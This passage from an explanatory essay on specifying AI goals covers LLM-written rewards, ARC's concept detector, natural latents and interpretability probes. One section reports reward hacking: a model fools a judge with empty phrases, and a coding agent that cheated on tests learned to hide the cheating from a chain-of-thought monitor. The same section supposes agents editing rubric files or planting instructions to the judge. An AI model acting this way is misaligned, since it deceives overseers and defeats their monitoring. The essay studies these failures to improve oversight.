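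Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, tested a case closer to the specification problem. Their language model wrote the reward without seeing the final measure of success, and the instructions covered how to do the task as well as finishing it. In a simulation called Rescue World, an agent is told to deliver all supplies of one type before starting another, and to avoid dangerous areas while carrying them. In a simulated household called iTHOR, an agent moving apples and eggs to a sink is told to alternate between the two, and to keep away from a stool whenever it is fetching or delivering an egg. In a cooking game, the agent is told to chop vegetables in a requested order.

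An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state $s$ and the next action $a$. It can't express "deliver a different item from last time", because the state does not record the last delivery. The method therefore uses one function, $\tilde r_H(o^-,s,o)$, to score the choice of the next subtask $o$ given the previous subtask $o^-$, and another, $\tilde r_L(s,o,a)$, to score each action within a subtask. The designers add both to the existing rewards for finishing the work.

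GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards for each setting, and a program discarded those that did not run. Qian and colleagues trained agents on the rest, kept those that completed the task, and checked their behaviour against rewards experts had written by hand. The table gives the share that achieved the best possible score. In the cooking game, the method generated only the reward for choosing subtasks.

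| Simulation | Task reward only | One reward function from language | Two reward functions from language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR household | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Cooking game | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

The single reward functions failed in several ways. Some referred to variables that did not exist, and others inferred the last delivery from where the agent was standing. In iTHOR, the code penalised being near the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an egg, so the agent had no reason to avoid the stool on the way. Agents given this reward scored −35.2 on average for avoiding the stool, worse than the −23.4 of agents without the instruction. GPT-4o presumably understood "keep away from the stool", since it could write nearly correct code for it, but the reward the agent received did not express the instruction.

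Two functions were much better but still fell short of the best score in 7% to 38% of the agents that finished the task. A designer who used this method would therefore need some way to pick out the good functions. The researchers had already written the correct rewards by hand, which they could do because the instructions were fairly precise, but nobody has done this for "do not destroy the world".

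Qian and colleagues also had 30 people watch videos of the agents and rate from 1 to 5 how well they followed the instructions. Agents trained with two functions averaged 4.64 overall in Rescue World, against 3.46 for a single function. For chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The ratings did not always match the hand-written measure, even for the order of chopping vegetables. In the cooking game, 92.9% of the agents trained with two functions got the best possible score on that measure, but only 71.4% got a perfect rating from every viewer.

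### Optimising against a model judge

Agreement with people on ordinary cases does not show how a judge will hold up once a system trains against it. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022 by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts and then optimised a language model against those judges. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, which measures how far optimisation has moved it. When the system generated many answers and kept the one that the small judge liked best, the stand-in's score followed

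$$d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge. The score rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, and beyond $d=\alpha/\beta$ the answers are worse than before any optimisation. Larger judges produced a higher peak. This fits Barnett's hope that better models make better judges, but the curve still turned down.

Language models that judge in words have similar weaknesses. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues reported a training run in which one model answered questions and another judged whether the answers were correct. The first model learned to reply with only an opening phrase, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, and the judge marked it correct. When tested, several widely used judges, including GPT-4o, sometimes accepted such phrases, or even a single colon, as correct answers. Training a judge on examples of these fake answers nearly eliminated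 the error, but like patches to the Outcome Pump, this works for fakes that somebody has already found.

Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a judge that looked for cheating by an agent learning to write code. The agent had found ways to pass tests without doing the work. The judge, a GPT-4o monitor that read the agent's written reasoning, caught 95% of certain cheats, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the agent's actions. It worked well because nothing had trained the agent to get past it. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agent, with enough training, went on cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, and the monitor could no longer detect it.

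Instead of persuading the judge, an agent that can act on a computer might edit the rubric file or put instructions to the judge in its own output. This is a modern form of Yudkowsky's objection about the button. Barnett's answer, that supervisors can stay in control, is plausible for a system that produces text for review and has no access to the judge, but it is harder to defend for an agent with broad access to the machines that train it.

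These results come from a handful of judges and tasks, so they do not give a general rate of failure. Training against a judge may still be useful, since developers can stop early, replace a judge that has become easy to fool, or have people check a sample of its verdicts. But a judge's accuracy on ordinary examples is weak evidence of how much optimisation it can withstand, and Barnett's evidence from GPT-4 came from ordinary examples.

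### Specification, formal specification or neither

A written rubric together with a particular judge is a specification, because it fixes what training will reward. The prose instruction alone is also a specification, though it leaves more open. Su and colleagues note that different models, or one model with different prompts, may write very different rewards from the same words. Their example is "agents should cooperate", which could mean sharing resources, staying out of one another's way or actively helping.

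Reward code is a formal specification. Once GPT-4o has written a function for keeping away from the stool, the function returns a number in every state without further interpretation. The translation from the instruction to the code is informal, and the iTHOR results show how it can go wrong. Language models have made formal specifications much easier to write, but designers still have to find out whether the code matches what they asked for.

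If developers fix a model judge's weights and prompt and remove any randomness, its verdict follows from arithmetic, and no person has to decide anything. This literally satisfies the definition of "formal". But people want formal specifications partly so that they can work out what the rules imply, and nobody can do this with billions of weights. Nobody can yet prove that an AI meets such a specification either, which Dalrymple and colleagues would require. They also require verdicts on the state of the world itself, while the judge scores a photograph or a log, which the agent may have influenced.

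A model used as a judge specifies its own verdicts exactly, but it specifies "strawberry" only as far as those verdicts match the human concept. They nearly always match when an agent takes fruit from a punnet and a person looks at the plate afterwards, and Barnett's argument is right for that task. A specification of "do not destroy the world" has to hold for plans that nobody has described, against a system that may gain from finding a mistake in it. A model's verdict is still a proxy for that purpose. Developers might do better to take the concept from the network's internal activity instead of its answers, if they can identify it there.

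## Formal tests for identifying a concept inside a model

A network trained on text and pictures will contain many patterns of activity that correlate with the presence of strawberries. One may track redness, another summer fruit in general, and another the chance that a person would say "strawberry". Designers who want to tie a goal to the right pattern need a test that distinguishes the concept of a strawberry from these correlated features.

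In 2022, ARC proposed a test that treats a concept as whatever explains a correlation among observations. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell treat a concept as a summary of what separate parts of the world have in common, and they have proved when two agents must share such a summary. Both are relevant to ontology identification.

### The reason behind a correlation

ARC imagines scientists who observe the Game of Life only through two sensors, A and B, placed 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps (0.1% of 0.1%). The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing that a glider is a pattern of five live cells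 that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

The scientists then train a model to reproduce the sensor records. Suppose the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps. ARC wants to search this model for a *heuristic argument*, an estimate that treats events as independent unless there is a reason not to. The crudest such argument treats every cell as independent and gives the chance rate of 0.0001%.

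A better argument adds a chain of events. The five cells of a glider appear in the starting grid with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, the cells ahead of the glider are probably empty, and the rules then carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B. The 0.004% fits a simple count, since five particular cells are all alive with probability $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and a glider takes four shapes as it moves. The argument predicts forty times the chance rate but less than half the observed rate. It leaves out gliders that form later and underestimates the debris in their way. ARC thinks a little work would improve it.

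### From an explanation to a detector

The explanation refers to two events inside the model: the five cells appear, and nothing gets in their way. When A and B next fire in sequence, a program can check whether both events happened in the model's run. If they did, a glider caused the pattern. If not, the pattern was a coincidence or had another cause. Christiano, replying to a reader of ARC's post, wrote that the scientists don't need to understand the explanation, although the method does have to examine the model's internals. This matters for a network with trillions of parameters, where people may be unable to put the explanation into words.

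A realistic model would contain several reasons for the same pattern. Besides gliders, A and B might fire by coincidence, or an "acorn", a small pattern that spreads widely, might appear between them and set off both. An argument that listed all three would accept all three. Coincidence drops out because it contributes nothing to the correlation. To exclude acorns, the scientists can demand that an argument account for only 99.9% of the correlation. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of arguments that do so on the training data. The detector then uses the rule

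$$\text{accept a new record } x \iff \text{every argument in } \mathcal{A} \text{ also covers } x.$$

If gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation, an argument about gliders alone belongs to $\mathcal{A}$. That argument does not cover a record that an acorn produced, so the detector rejects that record.

This rule could reject every new record. Any new record has some irrelevant feature that was rare in training, such as one distant cell being alive and another dead. Someone could split the glider argument into cases with and without that feature, then throw away the cases with it. The remaining argument still explains nearly all of the training correlation but does not cover the new record. ARC hopes to prevent this by using the fact that the glider's journey never depends on the irrelevant cells. An argument that doesn't use an assumption might still count as covering cases where the assumption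 fails. Alternatively, the scientists might fix one argument at the start and consider only parts of it. ARC called both ideas plausible but had proved neither.

### Gliders from unusual sources

In the game of life, patterns called glider guns emit streams of gliders. Most people would still call these gliders. But the argument that explains the training data includes how gliders arise by chance in the starting grid, so it does not cover gliders produced by a gun. The scientists wanted to detect gliders, but their detector rejects anything with an unfamiliar history, so it is an anomaly detector.

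They could add glider guns to the training data if they had reliable examples. ARC worries that the corresponding real-world examples may occur only where there are advanced AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool the people who label the data.

To repair this, ARC suggests looking for the *latest common cause* of the two firings. The gun comes before the glider in the chain of causes, and the glider passing A is the last event on which both firings depend. So the scientists consider only arguments that explain the correlation in training, why A fired this time, and why B fired this time. They accept the record if all of these arguments also cover its A–B pattern. Explaining B's firing should require the claim that a glider passed A and met no debris, which also explains the training data. If two different gliders set off the sensors, an argument can explain each firing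 separately, and the detector rejects the record.

The same idea would help with the webcam example, because the fruit is the latest common cause of several independent observations, such as a photograph, a smell and a chemical test. If all the observations passed through the woman who presses the button, her belief would be the latest common cause instead. ARC was not sure that this repair would work, or how generally it makes sense to speak of a correlation within a single record.

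### Which objects count as strawberries

For strawberries, the correlated properties include shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour. An AI's world model has to represent that shops and farms contain objects with all of these properties. The properties occur together because the seeds carry similar genomes, and they stay together because objects usually keep their properties unless disturbed. ARC would say that a strawberry is on the plate if the AI's model predicts the full set of observations and every argument that explains 99.9999% of the correlation also covers this case. ARC expects this test to give the following verdicts.

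| How the object came about | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A robot picks it in a field | strawberry | Its properties go together for the usual reason and survive the journey |
| A laboratory makes an imitation with the same look and flavour | not a strawberry | The observations do not come from a strawberry's physical properties |
| A machine copies a strawberry atom by atom | not a strawberry | The properties go together because of the machine |
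| A laboratory reads a strawberry's genome, synthesises it and grows the plant | not a strawberry | The genes go together because of the laboratory's work |
| A robot picks it, smashes it and rebuilds it as good as new | not a strawberry | Rebuilding preserved its properties |

ARC is tentative about the last verdict because people may decide that a smashed strawberry is still a strawberry, in which case the rebuilt one should count too.

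Whether the detector accepts fakes depends on how common they are in the training data. An argument can leave out about one part in a million of the correlation and still reach the threshold. If fakes that passed every test were much more common than that, any argument that reached the threshold would have to mention them, and the detector would accept fakes. The designers therefore have to make their tests strict enough that hardly any fake passes. The pincushion that fooled an earlier detector, at one object in ten million, would be rare enough to exclude.

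If no robot had ever picked a strawberry, the ordinary argument about people picking and delivering fruit would not cover the robot case. ARC acknowledges that the detector would then need the latest common cause to work. The only acceptance in the table may therefore depend on the unproven part of the proposal.

A white strawberry would fail for a different reason, since it never produces the observation "red". The designers could choose other observations, but they would then be deciding which fruits count, much as people had to when they wrote the rules about colour and botany. The proposal is still a large advance on those rules, because designers need only supply observations that usually go together and do not have to describe the fruit.

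### The detector and the copying task

Any fruit that an AI made for the strawberry-copying task would have a history at least as unusual as that of the atomic replica or the regrown plant, so a detector with ARC's verdicts would reject the objects the task requires. If the AI were copying a given strawberry, the original would pass and the copy would fail. If both had to pass, the AI would have to find two matching strawberries that had grown in the ordinary way, and it would almost certainly fail.

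ARC at first thought the verdict on the atomic replica was a bug but later became convinced that it was right. Someone who asks an AI to move them from one place to another does not want it to kill them and put a perfect copy at the destination. This is persuasive for people, but a hungry person would happily eat a replica of a strawberry. The two cases differ in the purpose of the request, which the detector has no information about. Designers who wanted laboratory copies to count could include regrown fruit in the training data, so that any qualifying argument would have to cover it. They would then have to make sure that accepting these unusual histories did not also let in fakes.

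ARC remarks that defining the "identical down to the cellular level" requirement by this method would be more complicated and less interesting, but still possible. It considers "put an actual real strawberry on a plate" the more important problem, because the AI may be able to fool everyone about whether the strawberry is real. ARC wants the test to work even if the AI has to run a military campaign to protect a convoy carrying the last strawberry on Earth, and even if an equally elaborate plan could swap in a fake that no human would notice. For the cellular requirement, one could find "cell" in the model by the same method and then apply a matching rule to the positions of the cells. But cells made by a new technology would raise the same question about whether they count as cells.

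### What became of ARC's programme

ARC's later work concentrated on the foundations of such a detector, which is useless if a correlation in a network has no explanation that anyone can find. In 2025 Eric Neyman of ARC published a conjecture that, roughly, whenever a circuit has a property too unlikely to be a coincidence, there is a short explanation that a program can use to verify it. Christiano had left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute, but Jacob Hilton's overview of ARC's research later that year still included detecting anomalous explanations, alongside a newer aim of estimating how often a network will do something extremely rare.

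In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared ways to estimate the chance of very rare outputs from small language models. Extrapolating from a model's internal activity was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than deliberately sampling the inputs most likely to cause the output. Redwood Research, another safety group, had tested something closer to the glider problem in 2023. It built four sets of texts in which several measurements could all indicate success, either because the outcome was real or because something had tampered with the measurements. Its methods for distinguishing these cases beat simple baselines on most of the sets but fell short of the best possible performance.

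### Natural latents

ARC starts with a concept that people already associate with certain observations. Wentworth and Lorell instead start with two agents and look for concepts that both must have. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a series of numbers. Alice models them as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a complicated neural network. If Alice finds "the bias of the die" in her model, she wants to know whether anything in Bob's corresponds to it.

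Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, divide what the agents observe into parts $X_1$ and $X_2$, and call a latent, or inferred, variable $\Lambda$ natural if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that the parts are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

*Redundancy* means that either part alone determines $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer in any corner gives about the same reading, and once an observer knows the temperature, the movements of the molecules in one corner give practically no further information about those in another.

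Suppose that half of a grower's punnets hold only red strawberries and half hold only white ones, and that we take two strawberries from one punnet. Each has a leaf attached with probability 1/2, independently of everything else. The chance that both are red with a leaf is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. If the two fruits were independent, it would be 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but they share a colour. Once we know that the punnet is red, the chance of two leaves is 1/4, the product of the separate chances, so colour mediates. We can also tell the colour from either fruit alone, so colour is redundant.

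Other candidates fail one of the conditions. Errors are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the punnet | 0 | 0 |
| Full description of the first strawberry | 0 | 1 bit |
| A constant, which contains no information | 1 bit | 0 |

The full description includes whether the first fruit has a leaf, which cannot be learned from the second fruit. The constant does not explain the colour the two fruits share.

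### When two agents' concepts must correspond

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts, assign exactly the same probabilities to everything they might observe in those parts, and each have a latent that mediates between the two parts. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

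In the punnet example, Bob's latent accounts for everything the two strawberries have in common. Either fruit reveals their shared colour, so Bob's latent must contain it. For the converse, Bob can use a full description of the first strawberry as his latent, because this always mediates. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if she can read hers off the first strawberry. Bob could equally use the second, so she must be able to read hers off either one, which is the redundancy condition.

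The first half of the proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent and the mediation of Bob's, so it applies even to "strawberry", which is redundant but does not mediate. Either the look or the DNA of a fruit is usually enough to tell whether it is a strawberry, which makes the concept redundant. It does not mediate because white varieties differ from red ones in both respects, so the yes-or-no answer does not explain everything that look and DNA share. The natural latent is probably something finer, such as the variety. Still, if an AI's latent fully explains the connection between look and DNA, that latent must contain the answer to "is it a strawberry?"

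Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. If Bob's latent has a mediation error of $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and Alice's has a redundancy error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, and the coin's bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The median of a batch is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Both batches nearly always have the same median unless the coin is almost fair, so someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The flips are exactly independent once the bias is known, so the mediation error is zero, and someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty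 about that median.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but does not provide one, and the translation might be too long for anyone to find or use. An AI that tracked every particle in the punnet would satisfy the assumptions about Bob. Its state would determine whether the fruit was a strawberry, as the theorem requires, but would contain nothing that a person would recognise as the concept. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

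Small errors can also hide dangerous cases, because the theorem uses average uncertainty. If one in ten million objects that look like strawberries is a pincushion, appearance leaves only about 0.0000025 bits of uncertainty about what an object is. But a strong optimiser may put the pincushion on the plate every time. An AI that mass-produced fakes would also change the probabilities the theorem depends on, so appearance would no longer reveal what an object was.

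The theorem also doesn't hold up under small disagreements about predictions. Agents who almost agree can have very different concepts, a limit that Wentworth describes in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In an invented example, Alice and Bob each expect two random strings of a million bits. Bob thinks the strings are independent. Alice agrees, except that she gives a 0.1% chance to the second string being a copy of the first. For her, "the shared string, if there is one" is very nearly a natural latent, and it carries about 1,000 bits on average. Bob doesn't need this latent, because a constant is a perfect natural latent for him.

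Redundancy is a strong requirement, and much of what people care about may not meet it. For example, a recording of what someone said and a record of what they did may not each be enough to tell whether they freely consented. Psychologists have long faced a milder version of this problem in factor analysis, which explains people's test scores by a few hidden abilities. In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) treats factor analysis as a minimal model of networks that learn representations. He finds that the factors can't be uniquely recovered even when researchers know how many there are and have settled how to rotate them. Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that if the observations account for a share $\rho^2$ of a factor's variation, two equally valid versions of that factor can have a correlation as low as $2\rho^2-1$. This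 minimum is 0.8 when the share is 90% and zero when it is 50%. Full redundancy would raise the share to 100%, leaving only one valid version of the factor.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves that one training method learns a representation that recovers the hidden variables of a broad class of simulated worlds, up to a linear transformation. The guarantee holds only if the hidden variables follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so it does not cover a yes-or-no variable such as "this is a strawberry".

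### A withdrawn proof and a search for tests

Wentworth and Lorell also use a weaker definition of a natural latent. Suppose that a bathroom mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples at certain temperatures. An observer learns almost as much about the temperature from either the mirror or the person's skin as from both, but does not learn the exact temperature. Temperature is then a *stochastic* natural latent. The theorem uses the *deterministic* definition, which requires either part alone to reveal the latent.

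Researchers can search data for stochastic natural latents fairly easily, by looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two, but the guarantee about translation is much cleaner for deterministic ones. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. In the mirror example, the deterministic latent would be whether mirrors fog at that temperature. As a reader noticed, this works only if fog and goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures.

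They offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own in August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One step was invalid, and they could not repair it. They had written *Natural Latents* believing the result was proven, and its online version now carries a correction. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on the conjecture, but the conjecture affects how many real cases the theorem covers. They posted a new proof on 11 August 2026.

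Tests on real systems lag behind the mathematics, and the evidence that Wentworth and Lorell cite is indirect. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers find interpretable structure inside neural networks, and can merge networks or graft part of one onto another. These findings are what one would expect if concepts converge, but none of them shows whether a particular concept in a network meets the two conditions.

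### Whether an AI's concepts will match ours

The broader claim is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Topos Institute's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, slides from a talk by Wentworth, defines an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes this, partly because which summaries are useful depends on who is using them. A slug has little reason to distinguish strawberries from other soft fruit, and an AI might have as little reason to use some human distinctions.

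In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looks for the one belief that, if changed, would turn his view of AI into Yudkowsky's. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter. If human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's way of representing the world, then people cannot give it their values or even reliable instructions. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fitted its own version of "human". Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable in that case. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right about this.

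Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than his 2022 list of dangers, which described an AI's thoughts as utterly alien. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because thinking about electrons helps anyone predict the world. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and much less on *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand" if nothing in it resembles effort. He considers corrigibility and human values heavily reflective. Asked for examples, another participant classed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Someone else objected to "marriage", since a priest and a judge may disagree about whether two people were ever married.

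On this division, "strawberry" belongs with "apple", and both men should expect a capable AI to have a concept close to the human one. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed more about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at an intended goal, even when the AI has the relevant concept. Wentworth doubted that this was the larger disagreement, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this reliably either. He places some hope in finding the part of a network that searches for plans and giving it a different target.

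Most of the discussion concerned an imaginary AI that models everything as quantum fields. People exist in its model as patterns in the fields, but it never reasons in terms of people, companies or approval. One participant argued that it could still work out what "company" means by predicting what a person would answer if asked. The reply was that this works only while there is an actual person whose answers the AI can predict. Otherwise, the AI has to rely on whatever stand-in for human approval it learned in training, which may differ from actual approval. The objector thought that developers could always keep someone present, and that the rest was the familiar problem of making a system generalise well. Another commenter argued that an AI that could not grasp human concepts at all could not read human science either. It would have to rediscover that science by slow experiment, which would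 give people plenty of time to switch it off.

Yudkowsky's reply does not claim that an AI would completely fail to understand human concepts, though that last argument is a good one against such a claim. An AI could learn chemistry from books and still draw the boundary of "harm" differently from people, particularly in cases that no person has considered. This makes the prohibition on destroying the world harder to translate than the strawberry task. Wentworth returned to the question about a year and a half later and agreed that an AI would not use a concept such as "easy to understand" as people do, though it might need the concept to predict them. He did not think the first uses of a powerful AI would require many reflective concepts, since he would give it problems in science and engineering. Copying a strawberry is such a problem, except for the words "and nothing else". By then he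 also suspected that corrigibility was not a reflective concept, and that an AI could learn it from how any agent treats the intermediate goals of a larger project, pursuing each only as far as it does not interfere with the rest.

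## What interpretability can read out of language models so far

Formal tests for a concept assume that researchers can find that concept inside a model. *Interpretability* research, which explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal activity, tries to do this for real language models. If a model already represents "strawberry" or "harm", designers could locate the representation, check that it matches what people mean, and use it to define a goal.

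To serve that purpose, the readout would have to agree with people about unusual cases, such as fruit grown in a vat, and keep agreeing while a capable system searched for ways to satisfy it. It would also have to be short and clear enough for people to work out what it implies, or designers would only have replaced one opaque function with another.

### Redirecting a model's search

Wentworth proposed the most direct use of such a readout in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search*. He assumes that human concepts have counterparts inside the AI, and that the AI contains a general process for finding plans, which can work towards different goals much as a route planner accepts different destinations. Researchers would find the concept they want the AI to pursue and the search process, then rewire the search to aim at the concept. This would remove the inner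 alignment problem, because the designers would set the network's goal themselves instead of hoping that training had instilled it.

Wentworth thinks designers would probably have to build the target from the AI's own concepts, and might have to reset it repeatedly during training to keep a badly aimed system from developing first. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". He does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and somebody still has to choose it.

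A critic in the comments doubted that trained networks contain a search that anyone could redirect. Searching is slow, so an efficient network may consider only ten plans, and the result would then depend mostly on which ten it generated. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its rules of thumb for winning would no longer help, and its endgame tables would be useless.

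Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a point is a useful guide whichever point one wants to reach. He added that people switch goals all the time, and described a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. The first critic accepted that a network could work like this, but still expected real systems to rely mainly on habits that suit their training. Whoever is right about search, the plan also requires finding the concept, and researchers have several ways to look for one.

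### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model converts each *token*, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers, which it updates in every layer. Google's open model Gemma 2 9B uses 3,584 numbers per token. Much interpretability research assumes that a concept corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed pattern across these numbers that is stronger when the concept is present.

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns such a direction from examples. Researchers collect passages that mention strawberries and passages that do not, run the model on them, and record its activity $h$ in one layer. They then adjust a list of weights $w$ until

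$$P(\text{strawberry}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}$$

is close to 1 for the strawberry passages and close to 0 for the others. Here $w\cdot h$ means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results.

A simpler method, *difference in means*, subtracts the average activity on the other passages from the average on the strawberry passages. Suppose the activity had only two entries, averaging (3, 1) for strawberry passages and (1, 1) for the rest. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new passage with activity (2.8, 5) scores 2.8, and one with activity (0.9, 5) scores 0.9. The second entry does not affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

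Both methods need somebody to supply the concept. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for concepts without being told what they are. Networks seem to represent many more concepts than they have entries, so each entry contributes to many concepts. The autoencoder tries to separate them by turning the activity $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of candidate features, and then rebuilding the activity from that list:

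$$z=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. Training chooses the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0,$$

where the first term measures the error in rebuilding $x$, and the second counts the active features and multiplies the count by a constant $\lambda$. Some of the autoencoders that Google released for Gemma 2 have about 131,000 features, of which only ten or so are active on a typical token. A language model then reads passages that activate each feature and suggests a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

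*Steering* tests whether the network uses a direction. Researchers add the direction to the activity while the model is writing:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha w,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a sparse autoencoder they can instead fix one feature at a high value, rebuild the activity, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture. If the model starts to write about strawberries, the direction does more than accompany the concept.

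### Testing the methods against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 passages that expressed it, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary answers for contrast. The detection test also included difficult negative examples that used a related word in another sense. For "strawberry", one might use the word "jam" in a passage about traffic.

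The detection score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a second language model gave the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

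| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small part of the network (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
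| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at both detecting concepts and steering the model. Labelled examples helped researchers find a feature that detected the concept much better, but they did not improve steering. The gap was even clearer for the probe, which had nearly the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores. A probe's weights can include corrections for unrelated activity that interferes with detection, and adding those corrections to the network does not add the concept. A direction that works well for detecting strawberries may therefore be a poor target for a search.

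A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone is enough for a high detection score on these passages. A score of 0.94 is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the model's concept of a strawberry rather than the words that usually appear near "strawberry".

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the features had bad labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. After filtering, they kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but still did worse than prompting.

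This partly vindicates the method, but the LoRA score isn't directly comparable because it comes from a different list of concepts. Forum tags seem to be easier concepts, since plain prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also started with the features and kept those that fitted some tag well, whereas a designer starts with a concept such as "harm" and needs a feature for it. Their result doesn't show that such a feature exists. They also found cases where the model judge gave a concept score of 0 to text that was plainly about the right topic, so AxBench's ratings are themselves a proxy for whether text expresses a concept.

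In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The true features of real networks are unknown, so researchers cannot count how many they have missed.

### Harmful intent in disguise

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a concept closer to "do no harm". In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in a user's request from the activity of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources. Some test requests included *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get past a model's refusals, that had not appeared in training. Others looked harmful but were not, such as requests for synonyms of the words in an alarming text.

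An ordinary probe was almost perfect, with a ranking score of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data. The team has since given sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a wider study of probing, also found no consistent gain from combining autoencoders with simpler methods.

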